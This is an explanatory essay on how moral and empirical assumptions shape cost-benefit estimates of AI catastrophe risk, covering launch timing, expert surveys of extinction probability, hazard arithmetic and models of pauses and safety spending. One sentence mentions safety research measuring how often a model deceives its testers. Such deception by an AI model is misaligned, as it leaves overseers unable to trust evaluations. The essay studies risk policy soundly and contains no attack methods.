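# How Moral and Empirical Assumptions Change Cost-Benefit Estimates of AI Risk

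## What goes into an AI cost-benefit estimate

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge a policy by adding up its gains and costs in a common unit, such as money or lives, and comparing the total with what would happen without the policy. Governments use it to set rules on road safety and pollution. In the 2020s a small group of economists and philosophers began applying it to advanced AI, where the possible gains include much faster economic growth and cures for most diseases, and the possible losses include the death of everyone.

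Whether the policy under study is a two-year pause, a safety budget or an outright ban, adopting it and rejecting it both carry danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes this point about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He puts deaths from disease, ageing and other ordinary causes at 170,000 a day, and those deaths continue until there is an AI that could prevent them. He compares the choice to that of a heart patient deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation.

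A cost-benefit estimate of an AI policy needs four inputs: the baseline risk (p), which is the probability of an AI catastrophe if nobody adopts the policy; the risk reduction, which is the number of percentage points the policy takes off the baseline risk; the losses the policy causes, in deaths or money; and the benefits of AI if it goes well. Authors define "catastrophe" differently. In Bostrom's model, a catastrophe kills everyone at the moment of launch. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

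### Four decisions

Published estimates answer four different questions, and part of the disagreement between them comes from that.

Several authors compare launching AI now with never launching it. Bostrom measures the difference in years of life, asking whether people alive today can expect to live longer with an immediate launch or with none. Others measure it in living standards. Charles Jones's conference slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), weigh growth of 10% a year against a one-time chance that AI kills everyone. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare a world in which AI takes over and growth speeds up to as much as 40% a year with a world that keeps growing at 1.75%. The choice of unit matters a great deal because extra consumption adds less to a person's life the more they already have, while a tenth extra decade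 of life may add nearly as much as the first.

Another decision is how long to keep running an AI that is always dangerous. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that each further year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. Continuing is worthwhile as long as the benefit of the extra growth outweighs the risk to human life. As people get richer, another 10% means less to them and staying alive means more, so stopping eventually becomes the better choice. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so his "years" measure how heavily people use the AI and only loosely measure time.

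Estimates also depend on how long developers wait before launching. In Bostrom's version, safety research lowers the risk of a launch over time, but people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. He finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because a short wait is enough when progress is fast and waiting reduces the risk only a little when it is slow. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers the same decision from inside a laboratory. Another month of research adds knowledge that makes later development safer, but it also adds a month of exposure to the systems the laboratory already has. A pause is worthwhile while the first effect is larger. The paper measures the value of time only in danger avoided, so it does not count ordinary deaths.

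Lastly, someone who takes the arrival of advanced AI as given can ask how much to spend on making it safer. In the full paper behind his slides, Jones models a society that faces one extinction risk at the end of a period of about ten years and can lower it by spending on safety instead of consumption beforehand. The best budget depends on the size of the risk, how much spending reduces it, and how much people value the rest of their lives. Growiec and Prettner ask what is the largest share of consumption that people would give up every year, forever, to turn a risky AI into a safe one.

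Several of the answers in the table depend on risk aversion (γ), which measures how fast extra consumption or extra years of life lose value as a person has more of them. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Above 1, welfare cannot exceed a fixed limit, however wealthy people become.

| Decision | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now or never | Bostrom | Launch if the risk is below about 97% |
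| Launch now or never | Jones | Accept a risk of 33% at γ = 1, but 2% or less at γ = 2 or 3 |
| Launch now or never | Growiec and Prettner | Accept about 45% at γ = 1, but under 0.28% at γ = 1.5 |
| How long to run a risky AI | Jones | 40 years at γ = 1 and 4.5 years at γ = 2, if each year carries a 1% risk |
| How long to wait | Bostrom | Usually under ten years, and often no wait at all when the risk is low |
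| How long to wait | *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* | In its example, a 12-month pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from about 75% to 40% |
| How much to spend | Jones | 15.8% of GDP a year in the main case |
| How much to spend | Growiec and Prettner | Up to 87.5% of consumption a year to remove a 10% risk, at γ = 1 |

Bostrom's 97% launch-or-never threshold and his single-digit waits come from the same paper and are consistent. A risk can be worth taking when the only alternative is never to launch, but it may not be worth taking this year if it will be lower next year. A high launch-or-never threshold is therefore not an argument against a pause.

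### A worked case

Round numbers make the trade-off in waiting easier to follow. Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and 60 million die each year, which is close to Bostrom's daily figure multiplied over a year. Without a delay, there is a 10% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and a two-year delay would cut that risk to 8%. If AI goes well, it prevents all ordinary deaths from then on. These figures are all assumptions, and some favor one side or the other.

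Without a delay, 8.0 billion people face the launch and each has a 90% chance of surviving it, so the expected number of survivors is 7.20 billion. With a two-year delay, 120 million people die before the launch and the remaining 7.88 billion each have a 92% chance of surviving it, so the expected number of survivors is 7.25 billion. The delay therefore saves about 50 million lives in expectation. That is less than one year of ordinary deaths, and a fairly small error in the inputs would be enough to erase it.

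How small could the risk reduction be before the delay stopped paying? Call the risk reduction r, and let d be the share of the population that dies during the delay and would otherwise have been alive thanks to AI. A person's chance of coming through is 1 − p without the delay and (1 − d) × (1 − p + r) with it. The two are equal when

r = (1 − p) × d / (1 − d).

Because d is small, dividing by 1 − d hardly changes the result, and it can go. Writing d out in full gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest risk reduction at which the delay is worth its cost:

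**break-even risk reduction ≈ (1 − p) × years of delay × yearly death rate × share of deaths AI would prevent**

In the worked case, the break-even reduction in risk is 0.90 × 2 × 0.75% × 1, or about 1.4 percentage points. The delay reduces risk by 2 points, so it passes. A 2-point reduction would justify a wait of just under three years. The term 1 − p is there because the people who die while waiting would also have faced the 10% risk if the launch had gone ahead. The last term excludes deaths that AI could not have prevented, since they happen either way. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the break-even figure would fall to about 0.7 points.

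The formula counts lives and gives each the same weight, so it makes no difference whether a person loses two years or a thousand. It has no term for higher incomes, risk aversion, or a discount rate (the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less). It omits background risk (the yearly chance that something other than advanced AI destroys humanity or its future), which AI might lower or raise. It also leaves out outcomes worse than death and the welfare of AI systems, and it treats every input as known. The following sections examine these omissions and the formula's existing inputs, changing one thing at a time from the worked case.

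The formula also includes an assumption about whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. On the total view, all welfare matters, including that of people who will exist only if humanity survives. The worked case uses the person-affecting view, since it counts only the 8 billion people now alive. Bostrom also uses this view, leaving the total view for later work, and Jones uses it in his main estimate of spending. Under the total view, the loss from a catastrophe is far larger while the loss from two years of ordinary deaths is about the same, so the break-even figure drops.

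The formula also assumes a single planner who can choose to wait, and no such planner exists. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that beyond a critical market size they race even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value. In that situation, a correct estimate of the best delay would not be enough to make the firms wait.

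### Which inputs change the answer

An input matters to a decision if varying it within its plausible range changes the choice, such as from "wait" to "launch" or from "spend" to "don't spend". In the worked case, the choice changes at the break-even figure.

The effect of the baseline risk on the decision to delay depends on whether the delay removes a fixed number of percentage points or a fixed share of the risk. The break-even reduction is about 1.4 points at a baseline risk of 5% or 10%, and about 0.8 points at 50%. A delay that removes 2 points is therefore worthwhile throughout that range, and an argument over whether the risk is 5% or 50% would not change the decision. But there is little reason to expect the reduction to stay at 2 points whatever the baseline risk. If two years of research instead remove a fifth of the risk, as they do in going from 10% to 8%, the delay is worthwhile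 only when the baseline risk is above about 7%, and the same argument determines the decision. Both assumptions fit the worked case exactly, so an analyst who picks one settles a large question in what can look like bookkeeping.

In Jones's model of a risky AI, a small change in the yearly risk can reverse the best policy. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and in his model the AI is worth running only while the growth rate divided by the yearly risk exceeds that value. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the ratio is 10, and at γ = 1 the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years. With a risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, and the best policy is to shut it down at once. The threshold is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up" and says that the range of real uncertainty surely includes both, so the model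 cannot settle whether to run the AI. It does show that the yearly risk is the number a decision-maker would most need to know.

Varying inputs one at a time can also make an estimate look steadier than it is. When Jones changed single inputs to his spending model, such as halving the risk or making safety work less effective, the recommended budget never fell below 5.9% of GDP. He then ran 10 million simulations in which the inputs varied together, several of them over ranges that extended down to zero. In a third of the simulations the best budget was zero, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to lower it, a combination that the single changes could not produce. Still, 65% of the simulations called for spending at least 1% of GDP a year. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026), his business school's magazine, that he could not name the right amount but that it was far above present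 spending.

Calculation errors can change an estimate just as different inputs can. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction saying that his code had found local rather than global optima, and that new code found cases in which some pause was better than none.

### Empirical and moral inputs

Some inputs are empirical, such as the probability of a catastrophe, how much two years of research would lower it, and how many deaths a successful AI would prevent. Evidence could in principle settle these questions, but it may come late. Growiec and Prettner point out that there is no historical precedent or close analogy for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the most informative observation would be the outcome of the launch itself. Tests and research can still narrow the range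 of estimates, and people who disagree about these inputs can at least say what would change their minds.

Other inputs are moral questions that no measurement would settle, such as whether people who do not yet exist should count, or whether a year of happy life matters less because it falls in the next century. A plausible range for such an input is a range of views that thoughtful people hold. More data does not narrow that range, and averaging over it is much stranger than averaging over forecasts.

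Several important inputs are partly empirical and partly moral. Economists estimate risk aversion by watching how individuals behave, and Growiec and Prettner rely on such estimates when they prefer γ = 1.5. But those estimates describe people making choices about their own lives and money. Whether a government should apply the same number to a gamble with everybody's life is partly a moral question, and Growiec and Prettner say that the link is not obvious. The value of a statistical life, which is what people or governments pay per death averted when small risks are reduced, is also partly empirical and partly moral. US agencies put it at about $10 million. Economists can test that figure with surveys and wage data, but they cannot use such data to determine whether it still applies when the risk is that everyone dies together.

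Mixed inputs make it easiest to mistake a judgement for a finding. Growiec and Prettner give two answers to the launch question, 45% and 0.28%, using the same growth and discount rates and changing only γ. Two governments could agree on every forecast in that paper and still reach opposite decisions about launching an AI with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

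## Setting the baseline probability of catastrophe

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so almost every estimate of the baseline risk comes from asking people how likely they think a catastrophe is. Machine-learning researchers, experienced forecasters and AI safety specialists have given answers from 0.01% to 70%. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some arises because people were judging different events over different periods.

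### Surveys and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the main question was about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent received one of three versions at random: one with no date, one limited to the next 100 years, and one about humans being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. For the version with no date, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart also report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

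The current round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 and uses answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median doubled from 5%, but this probably overstates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. The sample also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

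The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a different approach, a tournament held from June to October 2022 for experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. One question was how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The AI experts' median was 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group, all domain experts, put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

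Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 4%. Metaculus scores users when a question resolves, but it could not reward them for correctly predicting extinction because they would be dead.

The MIT research group FutureTech published a panel study in June 2026 that defines catastrophe much more broadly. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. A risk counted as catastrophic if it led to more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing harm on that scale by 2030.

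Some individual researchers have given higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no time frame, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

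| Who answered | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% |
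| Concerned experts, group of 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, group of 22 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
| MIT panel | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |

### Objections to the surveys

Some critics distrust the people who run the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the wording of the extinction questions and the influence of effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, quotes the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who called the survey series a "well-funded panic campaign". He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main AI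 research association, who wanted a careful risk analysis rather than more questions about how much to worry.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that its survey did not disproportionately attract worried people. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. People who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and gave higher risks, so correcting for that would raise the estimate.

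Still, only 15% of those invited took part in 2023, and about 10% in the 2024 round. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as the rest. They would then make up about 26% of the field, although they were 51% of respondents in the 2024 round. The median would drop below 10%, but a quarter of the field would still put the risk at a level that most industries would find alarming.

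A more damaging objection is that survey answers may not reflect what respondents believe. In one experiment, researchers showed respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The extinction probabilities came out nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also says that it knows of no other study with this effect, and that respondents who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. These points are reasonable, but they do not establish which format gives more accurate answers. If the low answers were right, a model that counts only present lives would no longer justify any delay.

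Other critics doubt that anybody knows enough to answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims must be possible to disprove. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are rough and that individual answers change with the wording of the question. It argues, however, that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology already relies on some guess about the risk, and that leaving the risk out of the calculation is the same as guessing zero.

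In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models but warns that their answers probably echo the published polls. If so, they add nothing to the evidence for a baseline probability.

The surveys therefore support the claim that many people who build AI consider a risk of several per cent or more plausible, and an analyst who assumes 0.01% should justify that figure. But the surveys cannot establish whether the true risk is 5% or 20%.

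### Matching a forecast to the model

A forecast can serve as p only if it describes the same event as the model. The worked case counts only outcomes in which everyone dies, while AI Impacts' question also covers permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that nobody can tell how respondents divided their answers between the two, and says there is some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low. If that share is half of the 10%, the baseline risk in the worked case is 5%, and a delay that removes a fifth of it lowers the risk by 1 percentage point. Breaking even still requires a reduction of about 1.4 points, so the delay is no longer worthwhile.

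Ignoring the other half would also be a mistake, because people who survive under a hostile AI lose a great deal too. A fuller model would give disempowerment its own probability and loss. Growiec and Prettner already include irreversible loss of control in their definition of existential risk, so the combined figure suits their model better.

The MIT panel's numbers fit these models worst. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports the panel's 10% just after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI kills all humans, and a hurried reader could mistake the two for estimates of the same thing. The panel's 10% is the chance of a million deaths, which is one eight-thousandth of the loss in the worked case. That chance amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, fewer than occur worldwide on an ordinary day.

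The wording of a question can also affect the estimate. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", and a forecaster might leave out a war that AI only helped to start.

The time periods have to match too. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of the same event at 0.35% by 2030 and 12% by 2100. Journalists easily lose this detail. The Los Angeles Times' own summary changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

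Models that follow AI development over time usually start from a hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe in each month or year for a world that has survived so far. Suppose each month carries a small hazard h. The chance of surviving n months is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times, which is close to e^(−nh). Write H for the total hazard, nh. The probability of catastrophe over the whole period is then

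**probability = 1 − e^(−H)**

For a single month with a hazard of 1%, the formula gives a probability of 0.995%, almost the same as the hazard. After a year at this rate, H is 0.12 and the probability is 11.3%. After ten years, H is 1.2 and the probability is 70%, whereas adding the monthly figures would give an impossible 120%. As Lashkari sets out, Jones's model of a risky AI has the same form, with H equal to the yearly hazard times the years of use. A yearly hazard of 1% over 40 years gives the 33% risk that Jones accepts at γ = 1.

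The formula can also be inverted to give H = −ln(1 − probability). A 10% risk over ten years is a hazard of about 0.09% a month, and a 10% risk over a century is a tenth of that. Williams's 70% over three years is 3.3% a month. These conversions assume a constant hazard, which few forecasters believe. The tournament experts' medians imply a yearly hazard of about 0.04% up to 2030, 0.24% from then until 2050, and 0.15% for the rest of the century.

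A fixed end date causes a further problem when the policy is a delay. If a two-year pause moves a dangerous launch from 2029 to 2031, the risk "by 2030" falls sharply even if the launch is just as dangerous. A model with a single launch needs the total risk from that launch, whenever it happens.

Finally, the baseline and the forecast should match in what they assume people will do about the danger. The baseline p is the risk if nobody adopts the policy under study, but most forecasts are unconditional, so they already allow for some chance that governments and companies respond. If a forecaster expects the policy with probability q and thinks it would reduce the risk by r percentage points, the published forecast is p − q × r. For example, if strong safety rules would cut the risk from 30% to 5% and the forecaster gives them an even chance of passing, the forecast is 17.5%. An analyst who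 uses 17.5% as the baseline and assumes the rules would bring the risk down to 5% will estimate a reduction of 12.5 points instead of 25.

This correction may not be small. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A forecaster who knows this may expect some slowdown. In the MIT experts' estimates, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five with cost-effective safeguards in place.

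An analyst can also set the baseline too high by assuming no efforts to reduce the risk. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event where the organisers added the word "unimpeded" to AI Impacts' question. The audience's median answer was around 50%, though the paper also attributes the difference from AI Impacts' result to a self-selected audience and the passage of time. Neither figure is the right baseline for evaluating a two-year pause, because safety research and some regulation would continue without a pause.

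Finally, the worked case assumes that someone launches the AI. Growiec and Prettner distinguish the chance of doom this century from the chance of doom once transformative AI arrives. If a forecaster puts the total risk at 10% and the chance that such AI arrives at 80%, the risk given a launch is 12.5%.

### The worked case at 1%, 10% and 50%

The table changes only the baseline risk in the worked case. The last column assumes that a two-year delay removes a fifth of the risk, as in a cut from 10% to 8%.

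| Baseline risk | Break-even risk reduction | Share of the risk the delay must remove | Expected lives saved by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 points | More than all of it | −103 million |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 14% | 50 million |
| 50% | 0.75 points | 1.5% | 728 million |

The break-even figure only halves between the top and bottom rows, while the amount of risk that research could remove changes more. At a baseline probability of 1%, even research that made AI perfectly safe would not justify the wait, because 1.5% of the population would die in the meantime. At 50%, two years of research would justify the wait if it removed one-fiftieth of the risk.

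A very low or very high baseline risk can settle the question of delay by itself. If only present lives count, someone who accepts the sceptics' 0.12% can answer it without knowing how well safety research works. Between about 1.5% and 10%, where many survey answers lie, the answer depends on both the baseline risk and the share of it that a delay removes. If a delay removes a fifth of the risk, the dividing line is the baseline of about 7% found earlier. The median in AI Impacts' surveys was below that line in 2023 and above it in 2024, while the mean was above it both times.

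The baseline matters much less if a delay lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points. It also matters much less in models that compare launching with never launching, if their threshold lies outside the range of forecasts. Bostrom's threshold of about 97% is higher than every estimate here, including Williams's 70%, so his model favours launching over never launching on all of them. With Growiec and Prettner's preferred γ of 1.5, the threshold is 0.28%, and among the forecasts for the whole century, only the sceptics' is lower. A planner who accepts that γ would choose not to launch whether the risk was 5% or 20%.

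## Estimating how much a pause or safety spending lowers the risk

Thousands of AI researchers have estimated the baseline risk, but hardly anyone has asked them how many percentage points a two-year pause would lower it by. The closest thing is the MIT panel's comparison of risks with and without cost-effective safeguards, but it assesses a bundle of measures together and covers harms far smaller than extinction. A risk reduction can't be observed directly, because it is the difference between two futures and only one of them will happen. Safety researchers can measure whether a training method makes a model deceive its testers less often, but nobody knows how to convert such a result into a percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

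An analyst can assume a figure for the reduction in risk, as the worked case does with its 2 points. Jones's spending model also relies on assumed figures for what safety spending achieves. An analyst can instead derive the reduction from a model of how safety research works. This still requires guesses, but it splits one large guess into parts that people can debate separately.

### Danger per month and danger per step

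In 2014, Bostrom distinguished between state risk and step risk. The state risk from AI comes from having a system of a given ability in the world, where every extra month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The step risk comes from building a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far developers advance and, in the simplest models, not on how fast.

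Suppose that each month with advanced AI in use carries a 0.1% risk, and that each of ten steps towards stronger systems carries a 1% risk. If developers take the ten steps in 20 months, the total risk is about 12%. If they take 40 months, the risk from the months in use doubles, the risk from the steps stays the same, and the total is about 14%. So slowing down raises the total risk unless people use the extra time to make the systems safer. In this example, they would have to cut both kinds of risk by more than a seventh to bring the total below 12%. A full pause prevents the risk from new steps while it lasts, but the monthly risk from existing systems continues.

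The worked case assumes that all the risk comes at launch, which may make waiting look safer than it is. If the systems already in use carried a risk of only 0.03% a month, the added risk over a two-year delay would cancel out the 50 million lives the delay saves.

### A model of one laboratory

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, has the most detailed model of this risk reduction. It covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. The catastrophe it models is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, a broader outcome than the extinction in the worked case.

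A laboratory in the model divides its compute, meaning its chips and data centres, among three uses. At full speed, 50% goes to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that protects against every later system, so that

**monthly hazard = (danger per month + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)**

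At full speed, the two kinds of danger each contribute half of the hazard. The total rises steeply over the 18-month period, from about 0.5% a month at the start to a final rate that would mean a 70% risk if it lasted another month. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

The most important unknown is the productivity of safety research, meaning how much protection a month of work adds. Gan infers it from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group judged that full-speed development would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of catastrophe, and that the risk would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan models the caps as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant, and solves for the productivity that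 would lower the risk to 40%. Under these assumptions, a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

This "fitted productivity" is no more reliable than the two judgments behind it, and Gan says the scenario's numbers are not estimates. If the AI Futures Project had put the risk under the caps at 60% instead of 40%, the same equation would give about 3.6% a month, less than half as much. The equation also assumes that the whole reduction in risk comes from a year of extra research, although assessors could lower the risk in other ways, such as by stopping one reckless company.

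Even so, the monthly figure helps interpret the worked case, where cutting a 10% risk to 8% in two years means removing about 1% of the remaining hazard each month. The delay breaks even at about 0.65% a month, or about 0.8% if waiting carries some danger (Gan's starting hazard, scaled down to a 10% baseline). At Gan's fitted rate of 8.3% a month, two years would cut a 10% risk to between 1% and 2%. If only present lives count, someone who thinks safety research is a tenth as productive as that should be close to indifferent about the delay, because the rate would be near the 0.8% break-even point.

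### What a regulator could promise

Gan then asks whether a regulator could guarantee both that the monthly hazard never exceeds a ceiling and that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 0.016 each.

Without any safety knowledge, the final system would carry a monthly danger about 57 times the ceiling, even before counting the danger of building it. Safety research has to halve that danger 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If every chip is used for safety research and productivity matches the fitted value, each halving takes 2.9 months, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, which is the normal 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. Since 17.2 is 57% of 30, no rule can meet both the ceiling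 and the deadline if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value. Reaching 57% does not guarantee success, because the calculation leaves no compute for developing the AI.

Gan also constructs a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the laboratory uses all its compute for safety research and doesn't develop its AI further. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the laboratory can repeat its original development path with 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%. It uses the rest for safety research and reaches every stage exactly a year late. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as estimated in the fit. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not show whether any policy would work.

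Learn-then-replay leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as the fitted value, and 8% if it is 69% as productive. Going at full speed leaves a 75% risk at the fitted productivity. That risk would be higher if safety research were less productive, so comparing 8% with 75% slightly understates the policy's benefit.

Customers get no AI services for 30 months. Over five years they lose 13% of the services' value. This loss looks small because growing compute makes the later years worth far more than the early ones. Over two years they lose all of the value. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning and a 4.1% loss, which leaves a risk of 8%. These losses exclude deaths from ordinary causes during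 the extra year, which an analyst has to add.

Gan reran the scenario with a full-speed risk of 25%, 10% and 5%, lowering the ceiling in proportion, and the 57% and 69% thresholds did not change. People who disagree about the full-speed risk could therefore still agree on how productive safety research must be.

### Different kinds of pause

The effect of a pause depends heavily on what the laboratory does with the idle compute. Gan compares six rules in ten versions of the model. The versions differ in how productive safety research is, how far knowledge carries over to stronger systems, and whether danger continues after the period ends. In every version, the risk at full speed stays at 75%.

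In a pause with safety research, the compute that had gone into capability research moves to safety. In a customers-only pause, all of that compute serves customers instead. Compute floors reserve a minimum share for safety and for customers, which slows development throughout. A model lag forces laboratories to do their research with an older AI. A safety floor raises safety's share from 5% to 25% by taking compute from customers, and it causes no delay. The other five rules each involve a year of delay.

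| Rule | Points off a 75% risk, main scenario | Range across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 15.3 to 70.9 |
| Pause with safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 to 67.8 |
| Safety floor, no delay | 29.1 | 7.4 to 43.7 |
| Customers-only pause | 12.3 | 6.4 to 16.7 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 to 73.7 |
| Model lag | 6.8 | −12.1 to 36.0 |

The negative figures are increases in risk. A ceiling can increase risk when safety research is unproductive, because the laboratory has to slow down so much that the lower monthly hazard adds up to a greater total over the extra months. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, the ceiling causes 52 months of delay and raises the risk by 20 points.

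The safety floor matters for cost-benefit work because it comes closest to pure safety spending. It lowers the risk about half as much as the best year of delay, without the deaths that occur during a delay. In the worked case, a policy that took the same 2 percentage points off the risk without any delay would save 160 million lives in expectation instead of 50 million. Returns fall quickly, though. In Gan's model, half of all learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows only with the square root of the share of compute given to safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it twentyfold to 100% makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

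### How a pause can fail

In Gan's main scenario, a one-month pause at the usual level of safety research lowers the total risk if it starts before month 15.9 of 18 and raises it if it starts later. By then the existing system is already dangerous to keep running, and little future risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. For a customers-only pause, the cutoff is month 14.8.

If safety research achieved nothing, any steady slowdown would raise the risk, by 5.4 points under the compute floors and 16.8 under the model lag. A one-year pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because compute would accumulate during the pause and the laboratory would then pass through the most dangerous stages faster. A pause that started after month 12.8 would raise the risk.

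Many critics of a pause fear that developers will use this accumulated compute all at once when the pause ends, so that AI improves in one jump and nobody has time to find faults in the weaker systems along the way. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about compute left idle under an international agreement. Gan's more optimistic result follows from assuming that each step is equally dangerous however fast the laboratory takes it. If a rushed step is much more dangerous than a slow one, the early pause could do harm, and no measurements show which assumption is right.

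Critics also say that safety researchers need to study the dangerous system, or something close to it. Work on today's models may not apply to tomorrow's, so they think the best time to pause is just before AI becomes dangerous. Gan tests a version of this idea in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. The best start for a one-year pause then moves from the beginning to about month 9. Waiting until then removes 47.9 points of risk, only about 3 more than the 44.8 removed by pausing at once. That would favour pausing early, since a regulator who waits for the best date and misjudges it by several months could lose far more. But a threefold improvement is a mild form of the objection. If early research were almost worthless, pausing too soon would give up a much larger reduction in risk.

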